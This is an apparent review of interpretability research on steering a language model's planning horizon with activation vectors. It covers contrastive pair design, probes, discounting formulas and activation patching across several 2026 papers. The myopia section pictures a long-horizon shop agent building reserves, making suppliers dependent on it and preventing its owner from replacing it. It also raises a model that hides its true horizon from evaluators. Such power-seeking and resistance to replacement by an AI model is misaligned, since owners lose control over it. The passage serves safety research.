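# Activation steering of a language model's planning horizon and its side effects

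## What a planning horizon is, and how activations are steered

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activations while it runs. Researchers have used it on traits such as refusal, flattery and writing style. More recently, they have looked for a horizon vector, which pushes a model's answers towards the long term when added and towards the short term when subtracted.

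Most of the direct evidence comes from three papers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, compared how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent spans of time. Justin Shenk is an author of all three papers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

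### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. It takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Producing a page of output takes several hundred repetitions of this loop.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers (Qwen3-32B has 64). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this list the residual stream, which is now its usual name. The list has 768 entries per token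 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026), and can have tens of thousands in large models.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, then transforms each token's list on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the whole step as a sum:

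h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. This makes steering possible, because someone can add a vector to the stream in the same way a layer does, and the later layers have no separate channel that would mark it as coming from outside the model.

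The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the list before each part of a layer reads it. This omission is usually harmless, but after rescaling, a very large addition leaves everything else in the stream relatively small. A strong push towards the long term can therefore obscure what the model had worked out about the question.

### Adding a vector

Steering inserts one extra addition at a chosen layer:

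h ← h + αv

The vector v gives the direction of the push. Researchers who study horizon vectors usually scale v to length one, so that the steering strength α alone sets the size of the push, and the sign of α sets which way it goes. For example, if a toy stream has three entries, h = (2, −1, 4), and the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then α = 5 changes the stream to (5, 3, 4) and α = −5 changes it to (−1, −5, 4). The third entry doesn't change because the third entry of v is zero. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and rarely is any of them exactly zero, so steering usually changes every entry in the stream.

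Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model behaves as it did before once the operator stops adding the vector. Mráz and Shenk added theirs at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated, so the steering lasted through the whole answer. The vector usually comes from subtracting the model's average activations on one set of answers from its average on an opposite set, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

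*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CAA, tested it on seven behaviours, one of which, labelled "Myopic Reward", concerned time. On 50 test questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the myopic answer an average probability of 0.49. Adding the vector raised this to 0.66, while subtracting it lowered it only to 0.44. An instruction in the system prompt (the standing text placed before a conversation) had a larger effect, raising the probability to 0.81 by itself and to 0.94 when the vector was also added. Mráz and Shenk report no comparison with prompting, so it is hard to say what their vector achieves that a sentence of instructions would not.

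A shift in behaviour shows that the direction has a causal influence, but not what it represents. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a vector may affect several features of the model's representation at once, or produce the intended behaviour through an unintended mechanism. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so a vector made from such answers may encode abstraction and urgency as well as time. The term "horizon vector" is therefore best understood as describing how researchers made the vector.

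### Four meanings of "horizon"

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, to run a shop for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and writes to suppliers. People who discuss the agent's "horizon" could mean any of four things.

One kind of planning horizon is the deadline in the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define a time horizon as the future moment at which an agent's outcomes are judged against its objective, and point out that it acts as a constraint. For example, if a firm will judge a shop's results on 31 December, stock that arrives in February is useless at any price. Often the prompt names no date and the model has to infer one. Gupta and Shenk tested prompts that name the time scale and prompts that only hint at it. They also built a graded series from one day to 500 years.

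Time preference is how much less the agent values an outcome because it comes later. Two agents with the same year-end deadline can have different time preferences. One might sell the winter coats in July for whatever they fetch, while the other stores them until November. Time preference appears only in choices between something sooner and something later. The next part explains the arithmetic.

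Lookahead is computation the model does now that prepares for tokens or actions still to come. For example, while the agent writes the first line of an order to a supplier, its activations may already contain information about the total at the bottom. Lookahead is naturally measured in tokens, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish it from horizons in real time. A model could write a ten-year plan for the shop with very little lookahead, and it could prepare a rhyme a full line ahead in a poem that isn't about the future.

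Researchers can also easily see lookahead where there is none. They often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether some property can be read from them. The project page *What is temporal awareness?* describes a code-writing test in which a function's name and inputs alone predicted what came later as accurately as the model's internals did, so a successful probe in that test would have been little evidence of planning.

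The last meaning is the length of task a model can complete. An agent running a shop might, for example, lose track by September of which invoices it has paid. This ability is separate from how much weight the agent gives to the future. An agent may weigh November against July sensibly and still be unable to keep the shop running until November, while a very capable agent might carry out a year's work without error and give weight only to each day's takings.

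These four can differ in practice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 29 other models 960 investment prompts, each offering a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum (100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars) in ten years. Where the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the Qwen model picked the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its answer depended largely on the order of the two options and almost not at all on the size of the reward, so it wasn't wavering over a hard decision. Yet the same model represented time horizons internally in order, from seconds to centuries. The deadline was present in the activations but had little effect on the choice. Several commercial models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time,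 though the smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

Mráz and Shenk found a different split between preference and planning ability when they steered Qwen3-32B. At their largest positive strength, the model made far more patient choices about money than it normally does, but its score on a travel-planning benchmark fell. Moderate steering had raised that score.

In the shop example, a vector may therefore change one of the four without changing the others. Subtracting a horizon vector might make the agent sell the coats in July. That would not show that the agent had stopped considering the year-end, stopped preparing the end of a sentence while writing its beginning, or become worse at running a shop for twelve months. It might not even show that the agent's preference about money had changed, since the vector might only have made its prose sound more urgent.

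### Discounting, with two formulas

The economics review *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines an intertemporal choice as a decision that trades off costs and benefits occurring at different times. For example, a wholesaler might offer the shop £1,000 today for its winter coats, which the agent expects to sell for £1,500 in six months if it keeps them. The standard approach multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on its delay and picks the option with the larger product. Theories differ on how the weight changes with delay.

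The exponential form multiplies the reward by the same factor for every step of delay:

value = γ^t · r

Here r is the reward, t is the number of steps until it arrives, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If a step is a month and γ is 0.95, the later sale is worth 0.95⁶ × £1,500, or about £1,103 today, so the agent waits. If γ is 0.90, the later sale is worth about £797 today, so the agent sells now. A small change in γ reverses the decision because the discount compounds over six months.

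The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937, using a discount rate ρ in place of γ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). He called it completely arbitrary to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple. In 2002, Frederick and colleagues reported that nearly every one of its assumptions had failed to describe human behaviour in at least one setting.

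The hyperbolic form describes people somewhat better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value, A the amount of the reward, D the delay and k a constant that sets how steeply value falls. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put k at about 0.013 for ordinary human subjects, with delay in days, and three to eight times lower for unsteered language models. With six months as 180 days, the human figure makes the later sale of the coats worth £1,500 / (1 + 0.013 × 180), or roughly £449, so the formula predicts that a typical person takes the £1,000. At k = 0.002, which is within the range for models, the later sale is worth about £1,103, so the model would wait.

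The curves differ most when both rewards move further away. Zentall (2021), in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, gives the example of someone who would rather have 5 dollars now than 10 next week. If k is 0.2, the 10 dollars are worth 10 / 2.4, about 4.17, so the person takes the 5. If both offers are pushed back by 30 days, the smaller is worth 5 / 7, about 0.71, and the larger 10 / 8.4, about 1.19, so the same person prefers to wait for the 10. This reversal cannot happen under the exponential form, because an extra 30 days multiplies both values by the same number.

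People and pigeons both reverse their preferences in this way. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* reports that the hyperbolic curve fit choices about 100 dollars modestly better than the exponential, accounting for 79.5 per cent of the variance against 73.5 per cent. Which curve fits language models is an open question, according to Rios-Sialer and colleagues. If a model discounts hyperbolically, its measured patience depends on when one asks. In January the shop agent might plan to hold the coats, but when the wholesaler calls in July it might sell them.

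A choice can also look impatient for reasons other than impatience. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for preferring sooner to later for its own sake. The shop agent may sell the coats early because moths might ruin them or a mild winter might reduce demand. A test that offers a choice between money now and money later measures both time preference and concern about risk, unless the prompt rules out the risk.

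### Myopia

In AI safety, myopia is stricter than impatience. A myopic agent gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon, such as the current step or the current episode (one self-contained run of a task). In the exponential formula, this means either setting γ = 0, so that only the present step counts, or adding a cut-off after which every weight is zero.

Steep discounting differs from a short horizon. With γ at 0.5 per month, a reward a year away has a weight of 1/4096, so it would still outweigh a present reward if it were more than 4,096 times as large. A myopic shop agent with a horizon of one day would ignore the later reward whatever its size.

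The distinction matters because safety researchers' interest in horizons rests on an argument about incentives: an agent that ignores the distant future should have less reason to gather power. Money, influence and protection from being switched off are useful for many goals, but getting them usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. An agent that runs the shop for the sake of next year's position has some reason to build up reserves, make suppliers dependent on it and prevent the owner from replacing it. An agent that counts only today's takings has much less reason to do so, since most of the benefit comes later. None of the three horizon papers tested this argument, and their own claims are more limited. Rios-Sialer and colleagues remark that a myopic system carries different risks from one that can scheme over long periods, and Mráz and Shenk suggest that time preference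 may be one ingredient of long-horizon planning and reward-seeking. Mráz and Shenk also worry that a model that internally works to a different horizon from the one it presents would be hard to assess from its outputs alone.

Whether a horizon vector could put the argument to use depends on three questions. The first is whether researchers can find the direction and add it reliably, in more than one model and on more than one kind of prompt. Gupta and Shenk's study of seven models helps answer whether the direction can be found, but they say they did not examine how steering changed what the models wrote. The second is what else changes when the vector is added. Mráz and Shenk accept that large additions may alter more than time preference, and they did not test whether unrelated abilities survive. The third is whether the vector enforces myopia or only makes a model less patient. On Mráz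 and Shenk's money questions, Qwen3-32B still chose the later reward 36 per cent of the time under the strongest steering towards the short term, down from 55 per cent without steering.

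## Building the example pairs and computing the direction

To build a horizon vector, researchers start with a set of questions, each with one short-term and one long-term answer. They run the model on every question twice, once with each answer, and record the residual stream after a chosen layer, which need not be the layer where they later add the vector. They supply the answers instead of letting the model write them, a technique called teacher forcing, so the two runs differ only in words the researchers chose.

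Each run produces one list of numbers per token. Researchers pick one token's list, or average several, so that each answer ends up with a single activation. The rest is arithmetic:

d = (1/N) Σ a_i^long − (1/N) Σ a_i^short

v = d / ‖d‖

Here N is the number of pairs, a_i^long and a_i^short are the activations for the two answers to question i, and d is the difference of means. Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gives the unit vector v, which steering multiplies by α. Because none of this requires training, Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

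### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and there are two questions, one about a household budget and one about a software failure.

| Question | Long-term answer | Short-term answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household budget | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Software failure | (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

The difference of means is (3, 0). Its length is 3, so the unit vector is (1, 0). If the stream is at (2, 5) on a new question, steering with α = 2 moves it to (4, 5).

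The second entry depends on the question and is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. This is why researchers use pairs rather than two unrelated sets of text. In a real model the cancellation is only approximate, because the layers mix the question with the answer in ways that subtraction can't undo.

Averaging doesn't cancel a feature that regularly accompanies one kind of answer. Suppose an urgent tone adds 4 to the second entry, and both short-term answers sound urgent. Their activations become (1, 5) and (1, 7), which average (1, 6). The difference is now (3, −4), with length 5, and the unit vector is (0.6, −0.8). Steering with α = 2 moves (2, 5) to (3.2, 3.4). This shifts the model less towards the long term than before, and mostly makes its tone less urgent.

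Adding more pairs does not remove a confound that every pair shares. An earlier steering method subtracted the activations of a single pair, and Panickssery and colleagues switched to hundreds to reduce noise. Incidental differences in wording vary from pair to pair, so they average out. If they are independent, 400 pairs leave about a twentieth of the noise in one pair. But if the short-term answer is always the urgent one, averaging does not reduce the difference in urgency.

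The same problem is easy to see in image generation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age vector made from descriptions of a young woman and an old man also changed the person's gender. Using descriptions of a young person and an old person, and taking activations only from the words for age, separated age from gender much better.

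### Three ways to write the pairs

The horizon papers use three designs, which differ in what they hold fixed between the two answers.

| Design | Question or opening | Long-term version | Short-term version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit time words (Mráz and Shenk) | What to consider in a roadmap | "What position we want in 10 years" | "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" |
| Implicit contrast (Mráz and Shenk) | The first priority after a system failure | "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence" | "containing the spreading damage before it escalates" |
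| One inserted phrase (Gupta and Shenk) | "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings" | "in five years" | "this afternoon" |

Pairs with explicit time words are the easiest to write, and their labels are hard to dispute. Mráz and Shenk used 500 such questions, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 500 pairs spread over 25 topics, from hiring to crisis response. But the two answers in each pair use different time words, so a vector computed from these pairs could make a model write "years" more often without giving later outcomes any more weight. The answers in the roadmap pair also differ in subject, since one is about concrete deliverables and the other about an ambition.

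Implicit pairs remove the time words and leave the reader to infer the horizon. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to draft 500 of them around ten contrasts, including fix versus build, harvest versus cultivate, and survive versus thrive. Claude and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it avoided stray time words and unequal vocabulary; whether its two sides matched in length and grammar; whether they matched in formality, hedging, specificity and sentiment; and whether the contrast was clear. The researchers revised or dropped any pair that averaged below 3.5. Claude was therefore scoring its own drafts, and no people validated the labels. The criteria also did not include whether the two sides were equally urgent.

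That omission matters because urgency is hard to keep out of implicit pairs. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their 300 implicit questions do not fully isolate the horizon. In their system-failure pair, only one answer describes an emergency, so someone could sort such pairs correctly by looking for the answer that sounds like an emergency, without thinking about time.

Gupta and Shenk did the most to keep the wording fixed. They had Qwen3-32B write a neutral sentence, then make a short-term and a long-term version by adding one time phrase at the beginning or end. The phrases were chosen only from a list of seven short-term and six long-term ones. The instructions banned words that suggest urgency or strategy, such as "crisis", "urgent", "soon", "strategic" and "sustainable". After removing duplicates, they had 7,469 sets of three sentences. Deleting the phrase recovered the neutral sentence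 exactly in 97.5 per cent of the short-term versions and 96.9 per cent of the long-term ones. The instructions also required the phrase to be in the same place in both versions, but it was in only 82.7 per cent of sets.

This mostly removes differences in tone and topic, but it leaves the time phrase itself, with "today" and "this week" always on one side and "decade" and "century" always on the other. Gupta and Shenk call the phrase a surface cue, and in several models their probes detected it best in very early layers.

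A less obvious problem is that the phrase gives the time of the action, while a time horizon is how far ahead someone considers the consequences. A household that puts money into savings this afternoon may be thinking about the next twenty years, and one that will start in five years may be putting it off. The "short-term" sentence can therefore describe the more far-sighted household.

Gupta and Shenk also built an implicit set, in which a stub such as "The household is" continues with an activity that usually takes under a week ("covering seasonal utility costs") or over a year ("developing a tax-optimized estate plan"). In 93.4 per cent of pairs, the two versions differ in length by at most two tokens. But the pairs contrast how long an activity lasts, which is again not quite a planning horizon, and the longer activities may also be more specialised. The pairs may also still contain some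 banned time words, since one of the examples in the instructions mentions "this month's credit-card balance" even though "month" is on the banned list.

Another remedy would be to vary the confound on purpose, as the image example suggests. Researchers could add urgent long-term answers (order the sea wall today, because it must protect the town in 2080) and relaxed short-term ones (spend a quiet afternoon tidying the stockroom). If urgency were equally common on both sides, it would average out. None of the three papers describes balancing its pairs this way.

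Mráz and Shenk made their steering vector from the explicit pairs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 of their implicit pairs because they didn't want a vector that partly encoded vocabulary. Gupta and Shenk, whose pairs were the most closely matched, took their direction from the weights of a probe and did not examine steered answers, so we don't yet know how a vector from those pairs affects a model's writing.

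### Which token to read

A ten-token answer produces ten activations at each layer, and these can differ greatly. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, added the letter of one answer to the end, and recorded the activation at that letter. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels almost everything else.

The drawback is that the activations also encode the answer's letter. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, whatever the answers meant. If the long-term answer were usually (B), the vector would partly steer the model toward writing "B". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this failure in a task with two fixed labels, "entailment" and "contradiction". When a model's mistakes fall mostly on one label,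 subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes gives a vector that makes the model favor a label rather than understand the task better.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided letters by joining each question to the full text of one answer. Their first attempt still went wrong because they took the activation at the last position in the prompt, which was a newline from the chat template. After the user's text, the template adds an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another newline. This final newline is the same token in every prompt, so its activation holds only what attention has carried there from earlier text. The researchers corrected this by finding the end-of-turn marker and using the token just before it, at the end of the answer.

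The length of the difference of means rose from 2.62 to 30.30, and the accuracy of the best probe rose from about 93 to 99.2 per cent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as essentially noise. That may be too harsh, since the activations at the newline must contain real information for a probe to be right about 93 per cent of the time. The vector's short length is also weak evidence of noise, because activations at an identical token probably vary less to begin with, so a short difference could still be large relative to their spread. Dividing by ‖d‖ also removes the length. The comparison doesn't include steering, so it doesn't show how much better the corrected vector changes behaviour.

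It is easy to choose the wrong token position. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that fixed positions often landed on padding (blank tokens that make texts equally long) or the end-of-sequence token. The researchers had to adjust the position for each model until it landed on the closing parenthesis after the answer letter.

Template tokens can work well, though. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared positions for vectors that steer a model towards moods, and found about 73 per cent success with one template token and 99 per cent with another. The position seems to need testing for each model and concept.

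Mráz and Shenk averaged the activations over every token of the answer. They steer throughout the answer, so they expected an average to work better than the last token's activations alone. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, left last-token directions out of their steering tests partly for the same reason. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which used vectors to represent whole languages, found that averaging worked better and attributed this to the last token's sensitivity to punctuation and position.

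However, tokens that are the same in both classes can dilute an average. In one of their datasets, Bajwa and Poesio removed the template tokens before averaging because these made up 53 per cent of a training example and were identical in both classes. With explicit pairs, reading the last token is a problem because the roadmap answers end in "years" and "days", so the activation would come from a time word. Averaging spreads that influence over the answer, and implicit pairs avoid it.

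We can't tell from these studies which method makes the better horizon vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues read the last token of implicit answers, while Mráz and Shenk averaged over explicit answers in a much larger model. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same kind of answers, and change only which tokens the vector is computed from.

Both methods record how the model processes an answer that someone else wrote. On other prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 choose between two investments. Activations for its short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were cleanly separate three tokens later, at the word "assistant". A vector from the end of a supplied answer may therefore describe text the model has read more than a choice it is about to make.

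### Why subtract averages instead of training a classifier

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, also produces a direction. It adjusts a weight for each entry of the activation vector until long-term answers score high and short-term answers score low. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression learns from all the training activations, whereas the difference of means depends only on the two averages.

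The extra information makes logistic regression a slightly better classifier. When trained on Mráz and Shenk's explicit pairs, it correctly classified 99.0 per cent of unseen explicit answers, compared with 96.0 per cent for the difference of means. On the implicit answers, the figures were 83.5 and 77.0 per cent. Mráz and Shenk still used the difference of means for steering.

The reason is that a good direction for sorting answers can be a poor one to push along. In the worked example, the two averages differ only in the first entry. Suppose that both entries also tend to rise and fall together from answer to answer, perhaps because longer sentences raise both. A classifier can then use the second entry to estimate the effect of sentence length and subtract it from the first. If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance Σ (a table of how the entries vary together), the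 best linear classifier points along

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ d

With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, d = (3, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), which sorts answers better than (1, 0) does. But as a steering vector, it would also lower the second entry, even though long-term answers are no lower in that entry than short-term ones. Because the two entries usually rise and fall together, this would move the stream towards combinations that rarely occur in the model's normal activity.

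Mráz and Shenk also added this correction for covariance to the difference of means. The corrected version reached 99.0 per cent on explicit answers, the same as logistic regression, and 80.3 per cent on implicit ones, about halfway between the uncorrected version and logistic regression. Much of logistic regression's advantage therefore seems to come from cancelling correlated noise rather than capturing more information about time.

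Evidence from other behaviours mostly favours the difference of means for steering. Bajwa and Poesio review two earlier studies of truthfulness, by Li and colleagues (2023) and by Marks and Tegmark (2024), in which the difference of means changed the model's behaviour more effectively than the logistic regression direction. In their own comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference of means also worked better for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but logistic regression worked better for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They attribute the reversal partly to their data.

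The choice may matter more when the two classes overlap more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, where honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate. Short-term and long-term answers separate well, so the two horizon directions could be similar. Mráz and Shenk did not steer with the logistic regression direction, and they list that comparison as an open question.

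Rios-Sialer and colleagues are inconsistent about which direction they used. When they explain how they built the vector, they give the difference-of-means formula, the 300 pairs and the length of 30.30. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the vector as the probe's direction and mention extracting the probe's weights for steering. The formula is probably right because it is the more specific description, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check.

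### Keeping pairs together

Researchers hold out some questions to test whether a direction works on text that wasn't used to compute it. Mráz and Shenk split their explicit set by question, with 400 questions (800 answers) for training and 100 for testing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained their probes on 80 per cent of their pairs and tested them on the rest. Both teams kept the two answers to each question on the same side of the split.

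One reason to keep pairs together is that splitting a pair stops its subject from cancelling out. In the worked example, suppose the short-term answer about the software failure, (1, 3), goes into the test set while its partner stays in training. The short-term average becomes (1, 1), and the difference of means becomes (3, 1). The second entry no longer cancels, so the vector now partly encodes the subject of software failure. With hundreds of pairs split at random, most of these subject differences would balance out, but keeping pairs together avoids them altogether.

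The other reason is that a probe trained on one answer to a question and tested on the other has already seen the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that it could then use the shared wording as a shortcut. This would not necessarily raise its score, because the two answers have opposite labels, and a probe that had memorised "this question means long-term" would get the second answer wrong. Either way, the score would no longer measure how well the probe handles new questions.

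Keeping pairs together isn't enough if the pairs resemble one another. Gupta and Shenk's implicit dataset began with 7,064 sets of sentences but only 711 different openings, and "The individual is" appeared 584 times. Repeated openings do little harm because they come before short-term and long-term activities alike, but a repeated activity always has the same label, so a probe could recognise it from training. Gupta and Shenk removed sets whose short-term sentence had already appeared, which left 6,397, but this check would miss a long-term activity repeated alongside a new short-term one.

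## Checking that the direction represents time

Researchers can compute a difference of means for any two sets of answers, whether or not the answers differ in time horizon, so they need to check what the resulting direction represents before relying on it. Reading activations gives weaker evidence than changing them and measuring the effect on the output.

### Reading the horizon with a probe

Gupta and Shenk trained a probe at every layer of seven models: Qwen3 in four sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished short-term from long-term sentences with 98.8 to 99.5 per cent accuracy, whether the sentences named a time or only implied one.

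They compared these scores with two controls. Accuracy averaged 49.4 to 50.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random before training, and 48.0 to 53.1 per cent when they replaced the probe's direction with a random one. The shuffled-label control was almost guaranteed to score near 50 per cent, because random labels contain nothing that a probe could apply to new sentences. The random-direction control is more useful because it shows that an arbitrary direction does not classify the sentences accurately. But neither control can detect a confound. If every short-term sentence also sounded urgent, a probe that detected urgency would pass both.

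The depth at which accuracy peaks is better evidence. In all seven models, the probe for explicit sentences peaked earlier than the probe for implicit ones. In Qwen3-14B, the explicit probe peaked at layer 3 of 40 and the implicit probe about halfway through the model. A phrase such as "this afternoon" can be read from the early layers, but a model has to use its knowledge of the world to place an estate plan in the long term. The later peak suggests that the implicit probe reads the result of an inference like this.

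Removing the time words did not remove every difference in wording, though, and probes can still get much of their accuracy from vocabulary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a probe could correctly sort about 80 per cent of their implicit answers after the first layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, when the model has done little more than look up the words. Accuracy passed 95 per cent around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2 per cent at layer 26.

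A harder test is to train the direction on one kind of answer and test it on the other. In this test, the accuracy of Mráz and Shenk's difference-of-means direction dropped from 96 per cent on explicit answers to 77 per cent on implicit ones. Chance is 50 per cent, so the direction achieved just over half of the possible improvement on implicit answers. Both figures are slightly inflated, because each comes from whichever of seven layers did best on that test set.

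Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried the opposite transfer, from implicit to explicit answers, and accuracy stayed above 95 per cent at layer 26. One explanation for the difference is that a direction computed from explicit answers relies partly on time words, whereas one computed from implicit answers can't because those answers lack them. The two studies also used different models, classifiers and token positions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

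A probe can also find information that the model hardly uses. Gupta and Shenk asked each model to label the sentences "short" or "long" itself. Pythia-12B labelled only 62.7 per cent of explicit sentences correctly, although a probe on its activations was right 99.0 per cent of the time. The other six models labelled between 85.8 and 94.8 per cent correctly.

### From one day to 500 years

A direction that merely separates two groups should not put ten time horizons in order. Gupta and Shenk tested whether the probe's direction does. They took 500 sentences about an awaited event, such as the birth of a child, and wrote ten versions of each, changing only when the event would happen, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". For each time phrase, they averaged the activations over all sentences and measured how far the average lay along the probe's direction, which gave ten numbers per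 layer.

The numbers rose roughly with the logarithm of the time:

position ≈ a · log(days) + b

Averaged across layers, this line explained between 90.5 per cent (Pythia-12B) and 95.4 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of the variation in position (R²). On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the time by a given factor moves the position by the same distance, so one day and one week lie about as far apart as ten years and seventy. Gupta and Shenk compare this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, in which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

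The pattern could also arise if the models represented only the order of the phrases, with "tomorrow" first and "in five hundred years" tenth. Gupta and Shenk therefore fitted a straight line to the phrases' rank, which treats every step between phrases as equal, along with three other formulas. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for each adjustable parameter, so lower values are better.

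| Formula for the position | Parameters | AIC compared with the logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in rank | 2 | 2.6 to 4.8 higher |
| Power of the number of days | 3 | about 2 higher |
| S-shaped curve in log(days) | 4 | 7.9 to 13.0 lower |
| Two line segments in log(days) | 4 | 10.7 to 19.6 lower |

The logarithmic line did slightly better than rank order in all seven models, but every difference was within the 6 points that Gupta and Shenk count as inconclusive. They still conclude that the models represent the size of a time span and not just its place in a sequence, because the logarithmic line did better in 97.4 per cent of the layer-by-layer comparisons. But those comparisons are far from independent, because neighbouring layers hold much the same residual stream and every comparison uses the same ten phrases.

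The phrases also make it hard to tell the two formulas apart. Each phrase names a period a few times longer than the one before, so a phrase's rank and the logarithm of its length in days have a correlation of 0.995. Only the uneven steps can separate the formulas, such as the doubling from six months to a year and the fivefold jump from one century to five. A set of phrases with much more uneven steps would be a better test.

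The formula with two line segments had the best AIC score and accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation. Gupta and Shenk set it aside because it includes the single logarithmic line as a special case, and they attribute the bend to the scale levelling off over several centuries. This is a weak reason to exclude it, because AIC already penalises the extra parameters. A better reason for caution is that AIC penalises complicated formulas too little when there are only ten data points. The standard correction for small samples would cut the formula's lead by 6 to 11 points, depending on how the parameters are counted. Even after the larger cut, it would stay more than 6 points ahead in Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-12B.

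Position along the direction rises with time over five orders of magnitude and probably flattens at the far end, so the direction tracks more than a two-way split. It is still unclear whether the spacing is logarithmic. The test also concerns the date of an awaited event, not how far ahead a model plans.

### Patching activations to find what the model uses

Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's answer. Researchers choose two prompts that lead to different answers, such as the same investment question with a short deadline and with a long one. They run the model on both and save the activations. Then they run the second prompt again, replacing the activation at a chosen place in the model with the one saved from the first prompt. If the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer, the model's choice depends on something in that activation.

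Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the movement as a fraction:

recovery = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second)

Here y is the model's score for one option minus its score for the other. If y is 4 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. They also put activations from the second prompt into the first and called the resulting loss "disruption". High recovery means that a component is enough to restore the answer, and high disruption means that the answer depends on it.

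Across 71 pairs of prompts about household investments, attention at layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component, with a disruption of about 0.56. Attention at layer 21 and the MLPs at layers 31 and 35 had the next largest effects. A probe and two gradient-based estimates of patching effects also pointed to layers 17 to 35.

That range is imprecise because it covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. Gupta and Shenk also found that patching the whole residual stream generally had more effect at later layers, and explained that fewer layers remain to weaken the change. The result for attention at layer 24 is more striking because that layer again had the largest attention effect in a different task, where the model had to classify goals such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming the city's top chef as short-term or long-term.

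Both tasks ask the model to pick one of two answers, so layer 24 may help deliver a decision rather than handle time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave this question open. In the goal task, the most important MLPs were in layers 8 to 11 and 18, well before those that mattered in the investment task. Patching pairs of prompts that differ in something other than time would help show how specific layer 24 is to time.

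### The turn boundary

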